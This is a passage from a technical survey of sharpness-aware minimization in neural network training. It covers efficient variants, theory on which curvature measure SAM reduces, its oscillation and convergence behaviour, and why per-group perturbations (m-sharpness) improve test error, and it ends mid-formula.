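Another option is to use SAM only near the end of training. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and switched from SGD to SAM at epoch 160. Its accuracy was close to that of a network trained with SAM throughout, but only the last fifth of the run required SAM's extra computation.

### Reusing part of an old gradient

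LookSAM, the method of Liu, Mai and colleagues, also computes the full SAM gradient only every k steps, but carries part of it over to the steps in between. It splits g′ into a part parallel to g and a part at right angles to it, gᵥ. In the worked example g′ = (1.707, 1.071) splits into (1.389, 1.389) and gᵥ = (0.318, −0.318). The second part turns the step towards the sharp direction. Liu, Mai and colleagues found that gᵥ changes much more slowly during training than g′ itself, so an old copy remains useful for a few steps. On the steps in between, LookSAM computes only the ordinary gradient g and updates with

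g + α · (‖g‖/‖gᵥ‖) · gᵥ

where α sets how strongly the old part counts. This is a rough substitute. With α = 0.7, the best value in their large-batch tests, it gives (1.7, 0.3) at the point of the worked example, where SAM gives (1.707, 1.071).

On the transformer, LookSAM with k = 5 matched SAM's 79.8% accuracy at 70.5 seconds per epoch, which removes three quarters of the extra time SAM takes. With k = 10, accuracy fell to 78.7%, while the time fell only slightly further, to 67.1 seconds.

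### Perturbing fewer weights, or using no gradient

*Efficient Sharpness-aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ESAM, which computes the perturbation for a random subset of the weights and scales it up so that its average over many draws equals SAM's perturbation. If the subset contains half the weights, their perturbations double. ESAM also uses only a selected part of the batch for some of the work. Skipping weights saves only a limited amount of computation, because backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first and must pass through the later layers to reach an early one.

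*ZO-SAM* replaces the first gradient with the gradient-free estimate described earlier, averaged over m random directions and scaled to length ρ. The second gradient, which updates the weights, remains exact. The idea is that an error in ε̂ does less harm than an error in the update.

*ZO-SAM* compares these methods on sparse networks, in which most weights are fixed at zero to save computation. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy and training speed for networks with 90% of their weights at zero, except in the SGD row, where the network uses all its weights.

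| Method | ResNet-32 accuracy | Images per second | WideResNet accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, all weights | 74.89% | 5,674 | 81.63% | 752 |
| SAM | 72.64% | 2,705 | 80.14% | 355 |
| ESAM | 72.49% | 2,297 | 80.23% | 306 |
| LookSAM, k = 5 | 72.01% | 3,981 | 79.30% | 543 |
| LookSAM, k = 10 | 71.62% | 4,272 | 78.84% | 593 |
| ZO-SAM | 72.20% | 4,350 | 79.91% | 576 |

The same sparse ResNet-32 without any form of SAM scored 70.44%, so ZO-SAM kept about 80% of SAM's gain and trained 1.6 times as fast. ESAM was slower than SAM, although Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly halving SAM's computation. The speed of such methods depends a good deal on the implementation and hardware, so neither result is likely to hold everywhere.

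A ZO-SAM step took about 1.3 times as long as an SGD step, which leaves time for very few extra loss evaluations, and so for very few random directions. In a space with a million dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.001. The perturbation must therefore be close to random, with only a slight uphill tendency. It is surprising that such a perturbation recovers most of SAM's gain, and the reason is unclear.

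### Perturbing away from an average

EMASAM, the method of Ratchatorn and Tanaka, gets its direction from the history of the weights. It keeps a second copy of the network, w̄, whose weights are a moving average of past weights:

w̄ ← 0.99 · w̄ + 0.01 · w

At each step, the algorithm starts from w̄, moves a distance ρ towards the current weights w, and computes a gradient there. It then uses this gradient to update w. Finding the direction takes only a subtraction, so each step needs just one gradient computation. Ratchatorn and Tanaka regard the recent weights as less stable than the average, and the move towards them as a milder version of SAM's move uphill. However, this move is not guaranteed to raise the loss.

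The averaged network w̄ is also the one they test, and averaging is known to improve accuracy even without perturbation. Their comparison includes averaging alone, so the effect of the perturbation can be separated from that of averaging.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM | Averaging alone | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.62% | 79.80% | 79.25% | 79.87% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.21% | 79.41% | 81.50% | 82.34% |
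| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.50% | 84.05% | 81.96% | 82.96% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 79.15% | 80.74% | 81.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.45% | 76.71% | 76.51% | 76.87% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 69.16% | 71.19% | 71.04% | 72.00% |

EMASAM beat SAM in five of the six cases, but on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks and on the transformer, averaging alone produced most of its gain over ordinary training. The perturbation added between 0.4 and 1.1 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, averaging did little or nothing for the larger networks, and the improvement came from the perturbation. The perturbation's direction matters, since a random one of the same length reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 74.90%.

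The comparison with SAM is slightly uneven. Ratchatorn and Tanaka chose ρ = 2.0 for EMASAM after trying nine values with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and the table reports the best score from that search, 82.34%. They ran SAM with the default ρ of 0.05 throughout, although Foret and colleagues had found that 0.1 or 0.2 worked better for some networks on CIFAR-100. To compare speed, Ratchatorn and Tanaka counted gradient computations per step, one for EMASAM and two for SAM, but did not time the training runs.

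## Which kind of sharpness does the practical algorithm reduce?

A SAM step replaces the search for the worst point in the ball with a single uphill move, and it leaves out the Hessian term. Because of these two shortcuts, SAM may not reduce the zeroth-order sharpness R0, even though R0 is part of the objective it approximates. Wen and colleagues worked out what SAM reduces when ρ and the learning rate are very small.

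### Three losses and the minima they favour

Wen and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating the loss near w:

- The worst-direction loss is the highest loss within distance ρ. This is the SAM objective, L + R0.
- The gradient-direction loss is the loss at w + ρg/‖g‖, the point where a SAM step computes its second gradient.
- The average-direction loss is the mean loss over random moves of length ρ, which is the quantity that the PAC-Bayes argument supports.

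Subtracting L(w) from each loss gives a corresponding measure of sharpness. When ρ is tiny, all three losses are lowest at or very near minimisers of L, so they differ only in which minimisers they favour. Wen and colleagues proved that the worst-direction loss favours minimisers where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is small, and the average-direction loss favours those where its trace is small. The gradient-direction loss favours those where the Hessian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small.

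This last preference is surprising. It arises because the gradient is zero at a minimiser and so has no direction there, but right beside the minimiser it has a direction that depends on which side the weights are on. For example, with L = ½(10x² + y²) and ρ = 0.1, the gradient just off the minimum along the x axis points along x, and the perturbation raises the loss by 0.05. Just off the minimum along the y axis, the perturbation raises the loss by only 0.005. An optimiser that truly minimised the gradient-direction loss would settle on the y axis, where the perturbation is never in the direction of large curvature.

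The table compares three minima, each with two curved directions, for ρ = 0.1.

| Curvatures at the minimum | Rise in the worst direction | Lowest rise in the gradient direction | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0275 |
| 6 and 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

A different minimum is flattest under each measure. The minimum with curvatures 6 and 6 has the lowest curvature in the worst direction, the one with 10 and 1 has the lowest in the gradient direction, and the one with 7 and 3 has the lowest average.

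### Full batches and single examples

SAM does not minimise the gradient-direction loss exactly, because it drops the Hessian term. Wen and colleagues proved that when every step uses the whole training set, this second shortcut undoes the effect of the first. Full-batch SAM then moves towards minimisers with a smaller top eigenvalue, as minimising the worst-direction loss would. With single-example batches, SAM moves towards minimisers with a smaller trace.

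They illustrate the difference with a loss in four dimensions:

L = F₁(x₁, x₂) · x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂) · x₄²

F₁ and F₂ are positive functions, and F₁ is always larger than F₂. The loss is zero whenever x₃ and x₄ are zero, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, so the minimisers form a two-dimensional sheet. At each point of the sheet, the curvature is 2F₁ along x₃ and 2F₂ along x₄.

Wen and colleagues ran three algorithms on this loss with small learning rates. All three quickly brought x₃ and x₄ close to zero and then moved slowly across the sheet. Full-batch SAM went to the point with the smallest F₁, where the top eigenvalue is lowest. Gradient descent on the gradient-direction loss went to the point with the smallest F₂. The third algorithm, SAM with batch size one, treated the two terms as the losses of two training examples and went to the point with the smallest F₁ + F₂, where the trace is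 lowest.

The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the minimisers form a smooth, connected surface and that the loss curves upwards in every direction leaving it. If the minimisers were isolated points, a tiny perturbation could not carry the weights from one to another. The full-batch proof also requires the top eigenvalue to stay strictly above the next one. Both ρ and the learning rate η must be tiny, and for full batches ρ must also be small compared with η. Practical training often breaks the condition on their relative size, because ρ usually stays fixed while η falls towards zero.

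The full-batch result is also local. The weights first reach the surface of minimisers and then move along it towards lower λmax, but they may not reach its flattest point. In some convex problems, described in a later section, SAM even ends at a sharp minimum. Moving along the surface is also slow, taking on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, compared with ln(1/ρ)/η to reach the surface. For η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, that is about 4,000 steps compared with 30, ignoring constants that depend on the loss.

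The trace appears in the single-example case because each example's loss curves in only one direction near a minimiser. This is true if the network has one output and fits every example exactly, since an example's loss then changes only when the output for that example changes. The curvature in that direction is both the top eigenvalue and the trace of the example's Hessian. SAM lowers the top eigenvalue for a different example at each step, and the average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian. This argument does not cover the usual image classifier, which has one output per class and a loss that never quite reaches its minimum.

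Most training uses batches of perhaps a hundred or a few hundred examples, and neither proof applies there. The full-batch argument requires the gradient to line up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian. Wen and colleagues point out that if two batches have different top eigenvectors, no setting of the weights can line up with both. Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023) instead derived equations that approximate SAM's steps by continuous random motion, for ordinary batches as well as full ones, in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*. They concluded that SAM minimises a regularised version of the loss, with noise that depends on the Hessian.

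No one has proved whether SAM with ordinary batches mainly lowers the top eigenvalue, the trace or something in between, but measurements show that the top eigenvalue falls. When SAM's inventors trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, λmax was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after training with SAM.

### Jumping across the valley

SAM lowers the top eigenvalue because it never comes to rest at a minimum. For L = ½ax², the gradient is ax and the perturbation always points away from the minimum. When x is positive, a step is therefore

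x ← x − ηa(x + ρ)

and when x is negative, ρ has a minus sign. With a = 10, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.05, −0.025, 0.0375, −0.031 and so on. It ends up jumping between two points on opposite sides of the minimum. Setting the new value equal to −x gives their positions:

x = ±ηaρ / (2 − ηa)

which is ±0.033 here. Gradient descent with the same learning rate would halve x at every step and settle at zero.

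With several directions, the jumps line up with the most curved one. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2023), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, proved this for convex quadratic losses and most random starting points, and Wen and colleagues proved nearly the same result at about the same time. On a quadratic loss, a SAM step multiplies the displacement in a direction of curvature h by

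1 − ηh − ηρh²/‖g‖

In the earlier example, L = ½(10x² + y²), ‖g‖ is 0.333 when the weights jump between ±0.033 along x. The factor along x is then −1, so the displacement changes sign but keeps its size. The factor along y is 0.935, so any displacement in that direction decays.

Jumps along y, by contrast, can't last. They would be much smaller, with ‖g‖ only 0.0026, which makes the factor along x about −195. Even a tiny displacement along x would therefore grow until the jumps ran along x.

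### Drifting along the valley

The jumps matter when the curvature varies along the valley floor. Take

L(x, z) = ½ · a(z) · x², with a(z) = 10z and z > 0

Every point with x = 0 is a minimiser, and the curvature there is 10z, so the minimum gets flatter as z gets smaller. The slope along z is ½ · a′(z) · x², where a′(z) = 10 is the rate at which the curvature changes with z. This slope is zero at x = 0. Gradient descent from (0.2, 1) with η = 0.05 moves to x = 0 and stops near z = 0.99.

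SAM keeps jumping at a distance |x| from the floor and computes its second gradient a further ρ up the side, where the slope along z is not zero. Each step therefore lowers z by about

η · ½a′(z) · (|x| + ρ)²

At z = 1 this is 0.0044. After about 130 steps the curvature has fallen from 10 to 5, and it continues to fall.

Bartlett and colleagues showed that the jumps therefore act like gradient descent on the top eigenvalue, with a smaller step size. The drift depends on a third derivative of the loss, here a′(z), which measures how curvature varies with position. For non-quadratic losses, Bartlett and colleagues assumed that the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector. Wen and colleagues proved this alignment under the assumptions above and followed the drift along the whole surface of minimisers. In their formula, each step moves the weights along the surface by ½ηρ² times the slope of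 λmax, in the direction that reduces λmax.

### Why SAM stops short of the minimum

Because of the jumps, SAM with a fixed ρ and a fixed learning rate does not converge in the ordinary sense. Earlier convergence proofs avoided this by shrinking ρ during training or by not normalising the gradient. In both cases the perturbation vanishes and SAM becomes close to gradient descent. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, kept ρ fixed and the gradient normalised, as practitioners do.

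Si and Yun explain the behaviour with a "virtual loss", a function whose gradient is the one SAM uses in its update. For L = ½ax², the virtual loss is ½ax² + aρ|x|. Its minimum is still at zero, but it has a V-shaped kink there, so steps with a fixed learning rate overshoot. A lower learning rate makes the overshoot smaller. They proved that full-batch SAM does reach the minimum of a smooth, strongly convex loss (a bowl with at least some curvature in every direction) if the learning rate suits the number of steps T. The remaining loss then falls roughly as 1/T².

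Lowering the learning rate may not be enough when the loss is not convex. Suppose a loss with one weight has small ripples, with minima at 0, 0.15, 0.3 and so on, and crests halfway between them. At x = 0.05, the loss rises to the right, so with ρ = 0.1, SAM computes its second gradient at 0.15. This is the next minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the update is zero and the weight stays at 0.05, partway up a slope.

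Si and Yun proved that full-batch SAM on smooth non-convex losses brings the average squared gradient norm down to at most β²ρ² in the long run, where β is the loss's maximum curvature. They also gave an example in which a remainder proportional to ρ² never goes away. With random batches, such a remainder can persist even on strongly convex losses.

Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, calculated the remainder for a family of full-batch methods with the perturbation

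ε = ρ · g / ‖g‖^α

Setting α = 1 gives SAM, and α = 0 gives the unnormalised version. For α above zero, the gradient norm provably falls to any level above (βρ)^(1/α). On the loss ½βx² with a learning rate of 1/β, the gradient norm converges to exactly (βρ)^(1/α). For β = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this value is 0.1 with α = 1, about 0.046 with α = ¾, and 0.01 with α = ½.

Adly and Le then removed the floor by capping the perturbation, so that close to a minimum it shrinks in proportion to the gradient. They tested the capped method, with α = ½, on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley. It reached a gradient norm of 10⁻⁸ after 174,433 gradient computations, twice as many as gradient descent needed. SAM's gradient norm was still 0.003 after 800,001 computations.

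However, if the perturbation vanishes on the valley floor, the jumps stop, and so does the drift. This is why the unnormalised version got stuck in Dai and colleagues' experiments. Si and Yun found the same contrast on the loss (xy − 1)², whose minimisers form a curve. SAM moved along the curve towards its flattest point, (1, 1), while the unnormalised version stopped soon after reaching the curve, as gradient descent did. Adly and Le do not claim that either SAM or their capped method selects flatter minima. Their method fixes a problem with optimisation, but in doing so it may lose part of SAM's preference for flat minima.

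### Which minima can SAM stay in?

The drift theory holds for tiny ρ and η. Larger values can be studied with stability analysis, which tests whether an optimiser can remain at a given minimum. Gradient descent, for example, can settle only at minima where the top eigenvalue is below 2/η.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, extended this reasoning to SAM with random batches. They call a minimum linearly stable if the expected loss of a run that starts nearby never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. They proved that a stable minimum, at which the network fits all its training data, must satisfy

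S · (1 + ρ²γS/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

S is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian, B is the batch size, and γ measures how strongly the gradient noise is concentrated in the curved directions. When ρ = 0, this is the condition that earlier researchers found for SGD. A positive ρ makes the condition stricter, so SAM may leave minima where SGD could stay. For example, if B = 128, η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the upper limit on √S is 113 for SGD and 103 for SAM with ρ = 0.05. S differs from both the top eigenvalue and the trace, although a very large top eigenvalue dominates it.

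The proof uses a simplified version of SAM, with the unnormalised perturbation ρg and a separate batch for each of the two gradients. Because normalisation changes SAM's behaviour near a minimum, the exact condition may not hold for the practical algorithm.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, kept the normalisation and obtained a limit on the top eigenvalue itself:

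λmax ≤ ∛( BΓ / (2ρη²) )

Γ is an upper limit on the expected gradient norm during training. If Γ stays the same, doubling ρ lowers the formula's limit by 21%. The derivation relies on several approximations, and its definition of stability, which is essentially that of Zhou and colleagues, does not suit normalised SAM. In the earlier example, SAM ends up jumping between ±0.033 even if it starts a millionth of a unit from the minimum. No fixed multiple of the starting loss can bound the later loss for every such start, so no curved minimum is stable under SAM by this definition. The formula is better taken as a rough guide to how the settings interact.

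The experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. λmax tended to fall as ρ rose in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and the trend was statistically significant in 49. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-18's λmax was 290.5 after training with SGD, 166.6 with SAM and 150.8 with a variant of SAM that adjusts ρ during training. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the variant's accuracy minus SAM's ranged from −0.01 to +0.53 percentage points.

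One of their results goes against the idea that flatter minima are better. Across all settings combined, test accuracy rose with the factor ∛(B/(2ρη²)), with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for both architectures. A larger factor raises the formula's limit on sharpness, so the most accurate networks tended to come from the settings with the loosest limit. However, the settings differed in batch size, learning rate and ρ all at once, so the correlation may simply reflect the harm done by a very large learning rate or ρ.

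### SAM at the end of training

If SAM's effect comes from its behaviour near the minimisers, the optimiser that brings the weights there should matter little. Wang and colleagues had already found some evidence for this when they switched from SGD to SAM for the last fifth of training. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on several convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied when they made the switch and kept the initial weights, batch order and other settings the same.

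A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs came close to the test error of full SAM training when it used SAM for only the last one to five epochs. The top eigenvalue also dropped steeply after a few epochs of SAM. In the reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of the run and SGD for the rest, test error and sharpness both stayed well above those of full SAM training.

Zhou and colleagues explain the late effect in two phases. The minimum where SGD has settled is unstable under SAM, so the loss at first grows exponentially and the weights move away. They stay in the valley because its sides become less curved higher up, where SAM is stable again. The weights then descend quickly to a flatter place in the same valley. As evidence, the researchers found no loss barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions.

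The drift described earlier may be too slow to produce this effect alone. With a late-training learning rate of 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, its timescale of 1/(ηρ²) is 40,000 steps, while five epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take fewer than 2,000. The comparison leaves out unknown constants, but it favours a faster process, such as escape from an unstable minimum. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why SAM has so little effect early in training.

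### Does a more exact search help?

SAM's two shortcuts save computation but make the algorithm follow its objective less closely. Several researchers have tested whether removing them improves results.

Dropping the Hessian term lowered the test error in the original test, described in the previous section. Wen and colleagues' results may explain why. With the term included, the algorithm performs gradient descent on the gradient-direction loss, which near the minimisers favours a small lowest eigenvalue and may leave the largest one large. This explanation remains a conjecture because the test covered only one network and used batches of ordinary size, for which the theorems do not hold.

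SAM's inventors also tried a better search for the worst point, training a WideResNet with up to five uphill steps inside the ball before each update. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The "rise found" is the increase in training error the search found at the end of training.

| Uphill steps | CIFAR-10 test error | Rise found | CIFAR-100 test error | Rise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
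| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

Near the end of training, the longer search found points with much higher loss, but training against them barely changed the test error. On CIFAR-100, the error fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

The rises in the table can't show which network was sharper, because a longer search finds worse points in any network. *1st-Order Magic* (Tiwary and Aananth, 2024) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured every network with a single uphill step. The rise in loss was 0.0048 after training with one step and between 0.0081 and 0.0096 after training with two, three or five. Accuracy was 97.3% with one, two or three steps and 97.4% with five, which does not support the paper's conclusion that a more precise approximation leads to worse generalisation. The sharpness comparison is also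 weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the measure is the same one-step search used to train the one-step network.

Tiwary and Aananth suggest that SAM works because its perturbed point always lies on the edge of the ball. To test this, they replaced the uphill step with a random step of the same length. Accuracy was 96.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM. On CIFAR-100 it was 82.3%, compared with 81.2% and 83.5%. The random step gave about half of SAM's gain, although the SGD and SAM figures come from the original experiments rather than new runs. Random steps of fixed length also reduce the average-direction loss, which could explain the gain just as well as the point's position on the edge of the ball.

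Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a more geometric account of why SAM works. They argue that, from the current weights, the second gradient, g′, points more directly towards the worst point in the neighbourhood than the first gradient, g, does. In the previous section's worked step, which starts at (0.1, 1), a move of length 0.1 along g raises the loss by 0.169. A move of the same length along g′ raises it by 0.1751, and the highest possible rise is 0.1754. Real loss surfaces are less regular, and Chen and Zhou found that g′ often points only roughly towards the worst point on them.

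XSAM searches explicitly for the worst direction. It measures the loss at a fixed distance from the current weights, in 20 to 40 directions within the plane that contains the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point. It then moves the weights directly away from the point with the highest loss. At a worst point on the edge of the ball, the gradient points straight outwards, since otherwise a sideways move would raise the loss further. Moving directly away from the true worst point therefore follows the exact gradient of the SAM objective. The direction of highest loss within the plane changes slowly, so XSAM searches only once per epoch and takes hardly any longer than SAM.

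Chen and Zhou compared SAM and XSAM with one, two and four uphill steps, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. SAM's accuracy was 80.93%, 80.91% and 80.65%, and XSAM's was 81.27%, 81.44% and 81.37%. SAM's decline at four steps is about as large as the variation between runs. A third method, which moved the weights roughly away from the end point of the climb without searching the plane, did slightly worse than SAM each time. Extra uphill steps therefore seem to help only if the algorithm also corrects the direction of the update.

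XSAM beat SAM in all nine combinations of three convolutional networks and three image datasets, by 0.15 to 1.01 percentage points, and by 0.18 points with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. XSAM has an extra radius to tune, which may explain part of its advantage. SAM beat SGD by 0.44 to 5.79 points in the same nine combinations. SAM's single uphill step achieved at least 60% of XSAM's gain over SGD in every case, and at least 85% on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

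## Why does it matter how many examples share a perturbation?

Searching more exactly for the nearby weights with the highest loss barely changes SAM's results, but changing which training examples the search uses affects them considerably. The SAM objective has a single perturbation of the weights, chosen to raise the average loss over the whole training set. In practice, SAM computes a new perturbation for each small group of examples, and this works better than using one perturbation for the whole set.

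### One perturbation or many

The m-sharpness of a network is its zeroth-order sharpness computed separately on groups of m training examples and then averaged. Adding the training loss gives an objective for each group size. With ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ throughout, they are:

- Whole-set SAM (m = n): max over ε of the average loss of all n examples at w + ε
- m-SAM: the average over groups of { max over ε of the group's average loss at w + ε }
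- 1-SAM (m = 1): (1/n) Σ { max over ε of ℓᵢ(w + ε) }

Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². At w = 0 both losses are 0.5 and their slopes cancel. With ρ = 0.1, a shared perturbation raises the average loss only to 0.505, so R0 is 0.005. If each example has its own perturbation, the first loss is highest at w = −0.1 and the second at w = 0.1, both at 0.605. The 1-sharpness is therefore 0.105, or 21 times R0.

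Splitting a group of examples cannot lower the sharpness, because each part could still use the group's shared perturbation. Most of the increase in this example comes from the difference between the two slopes, which has little effect on the sharpness when the perturbation is shared.

### Why practical training already uses small groups

Both gradients in a SAM step come from the same batch, so with a batch size of 128, 128 examples share each perturbation (m = 128), even if the training set has 50,000 images.

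Training on several processors often makes m smaller still. Foret and colleagues divided each batch evenly among their processors, computed a separate perturbation and SAM gradient on each, and averaged the gradients. With eight processors, a batch of 256 gives m = 32. Using separate perturbations is also faster, since a shared one would require the processors to exchange data one more time per step (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*).

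The hardware thus often determines m by accident. *mSAM* (2023) instead treats m as a setting to tune for better test results. Some other papers use m for the number of groups in a batch, so a larger m there means smaller groups. 1-SAM also differs from SAM with batch size one, because it can average the gradients of many separately perturbed examples in one update. Wen and colleagues proved that the trace falls for SAM with batch size one.

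### Smaller groups gave lower test error

Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with several values of m and found that smaller values tended to give lower test error. They also tested how well m-sharpness predicts the gap between training and test performance, using two public tasks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information rose as m fell, so sharpness over the whole training set, the version in their theorem, predicted the gap less well than sharpness with small m.

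Andriushchenko and Flammarion then compared training with no perturbation, random perturbations, whole-set SAM, and SAM with m = 128. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with a batch size of 128. Only SAM with m = 128 clearly lowered the test error. Random perturbations helped only marginally, and whole-set SAM did not help substantially. These results are hard to reconcile with the PAC-Bayes argument, which supports random perturbations and whole-set SAM.

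Computing a gradient over the whole training set at every step would take far too long, so the test of whole-set SAM used a perturbation computed from a second random batch. That perturbation is not fitted to the examples used in the update, but it is a noisy estimate of the whole-set direction. The test may therefore understate how well exact whole-set SAM would work.

Whether random perturbations help depends on their length. In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without altering the training images. Validation accuracy was 76.7% with SGD, 76.5% with a random perturbation as long as SAM's, and 80.5% with SAM. Without weight decay, a much larger random perturbation raised validation accuracy from 78.1% with SGD alone to 80.1%, but accuracy on the training images fell to 95.7%, while SAM's was almost 100%.

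The paper's formula gives this noise a standard deviation of 0.075 on every weight. In a network of about 11 million weights, the resulting perturbation has a norm of roughly 250, thousands of times the usual ρ of 0.05. Random noise can therefore come close to SAM's accuracy in this setting, but only at a much larger scale and with a worse fit to the training data.

### Two explanations that failed

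Andriushchenko and Flammarion first tested whether a smaller group makes the search for the worst point more accurate. A sum of fewer losses might be a simpler function, so one uphill step would get closer to its worst point. Their measurements partly supported this, as the gap between the sharpness found by one step and by 100 steps tended to grow with m. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and m = 1,024, 100 steps found up to ten times as much sharpness as one. But training with ten uphill steps did not noticeably improve test error, so the accuracy of the search can't account for the benefit of smaller groups.

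The other possible explanation was batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current group of examples. Smaller groups give noisier estimates of both, and this noise is known to improve generalisation by itself. Since m-SAM runs the network on groups of m examples, it might benefit from that noise rather than from the separate perturbations.

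To check, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each example and so does not depend on m. With batches of 256, m = 4 still gave clearly lower test error than m = 256 on both datasets. They concluded that small groups probably change which of the many solutions that fit the data well training reaches, and looked for a model simple enough for them to prove this.

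### A model that can be solved by hand

A diagonal linear network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … from the inputs x, as ordinary linear regression does, but it builds each coefficient from two weights:

βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

Training changes u and v, whose entries all start at the same positive number α, so every βⱼ starts at zero. The task is sparse regression, in which only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero. There are fewer examples than coefficients, so many choices of β fit the data perfectly.

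Let rᵢ be the prediction minus the correct answer on example i, and let cⱼ be the average of rᵢxᵢⱼ over the examples. With a suitably scaled squared loss, the gradient is cⱼuⱼ for uⱼ and −cⱼvⱼ for vⱼ. Under gradient descent with very small steps, one weight of each pair grows at a rate proportional to its size and the other shrinks at the same relative rate, so their product stays at α².

The starting value α determines which solution training reaches. If α is tiny, the coefficients with the strongest signal grow exponentially ahead of the rest and fit the data before the others have left zero. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 2. A formula by Woodworth and colleagues (2020) gives the final coefficients:

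| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

All three solutions fit, since β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 in each, but a smaller α gives a sparser one.

SAM has the same effect as lowering α. Without normalisation, its perturbation changes uⱼ to uⱼ(1 + ρcⱼ) and vⱼ to vⱼ(1 − ρcⱼ). To first order in ρ, the gradient at the perturbed point then gives

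rate of change of uⱼ = −c′ⱼuⱼ − ρcⱼ²uⱼ

rate of change of vⱼ = +c′ⱼvⱼ − ρcⱼ²vⱼ

where c′ⱼ is the value of cⱼ at the perturbed point. The first terms leave the product uⱼvⱼ unchanged, as before, but the second terms shrink both weights. At the end of training, the solution is the one that gradient descent would have reached from the smaller starting value

α · exp(−ρ × the total of cⱼ² over training)

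This result is for whole-set SAM. In 1-SAM each example has its own perturbation, so the average of (rᵢxᵢⱼ)² replaces cⱼ², the square of the average of rᵢxᵢⱼ. If two examples contribute 1 and −0.8, the square of the average is 0.01 and the average of the squares is 0.82, so the shrinkage is 82 times faster in 1-SAM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate that, when inputs are random and there are many more coefficients than examples, the total in the exponent is typically about n times larger for 1-SAM than for whole-set SAM, where n is the number of examples. With 20 examples, if whole-set SAM lowered the effective α from 0.1 to 0.09, 1-SAM would lower it to about 0.012.

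Their simulations agree with this. In one, with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, three of them non-zero, 1-SAM with random batches reached a lower test loss than the other methods. In full-batch runs with ρ tuned separately for each method, 1-SAM was still much better than gradient descent, while whole-set SAM was only slightly better.

The proof holds for very small steps, full batches and perturbations without normalisation. It also concerns a task where the correct solutions are sparse, and nobody has shown that this is true of image classification. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) adds that diagonal linear networks lack scale invariance, the property that enlarging some weights and shrinking others can leave the output unchanged.

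The result also changes with the loss. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied two-layer diagonal networks trained to separate two classes with the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. They proved that if SAM drives this loss to zero and the direction of β converges, the limit is the same kind of sparse solution that gradient descent reaches. SAM differs earlier in training, when it can rely on weaker features before shifting to stronger ones. They did not compare group sizes, but their result makes it harder to attribute SAM's advantage in classification to a sparser final solution.

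### A penalty on disagreement between examples

The average of the squares minus the square of the average is a variance. In the diagonal network, then, 1-SAM's extra shrinkage comes from disagreement between the examples' gradients. Luo and colleagues found the same quantity in a much more general analysis. They approximated training by continuous random motion and showed that m-SAM without normalisation follows, on average, the downhill direction of

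L + (ρ/2) · ‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) · tr(V)

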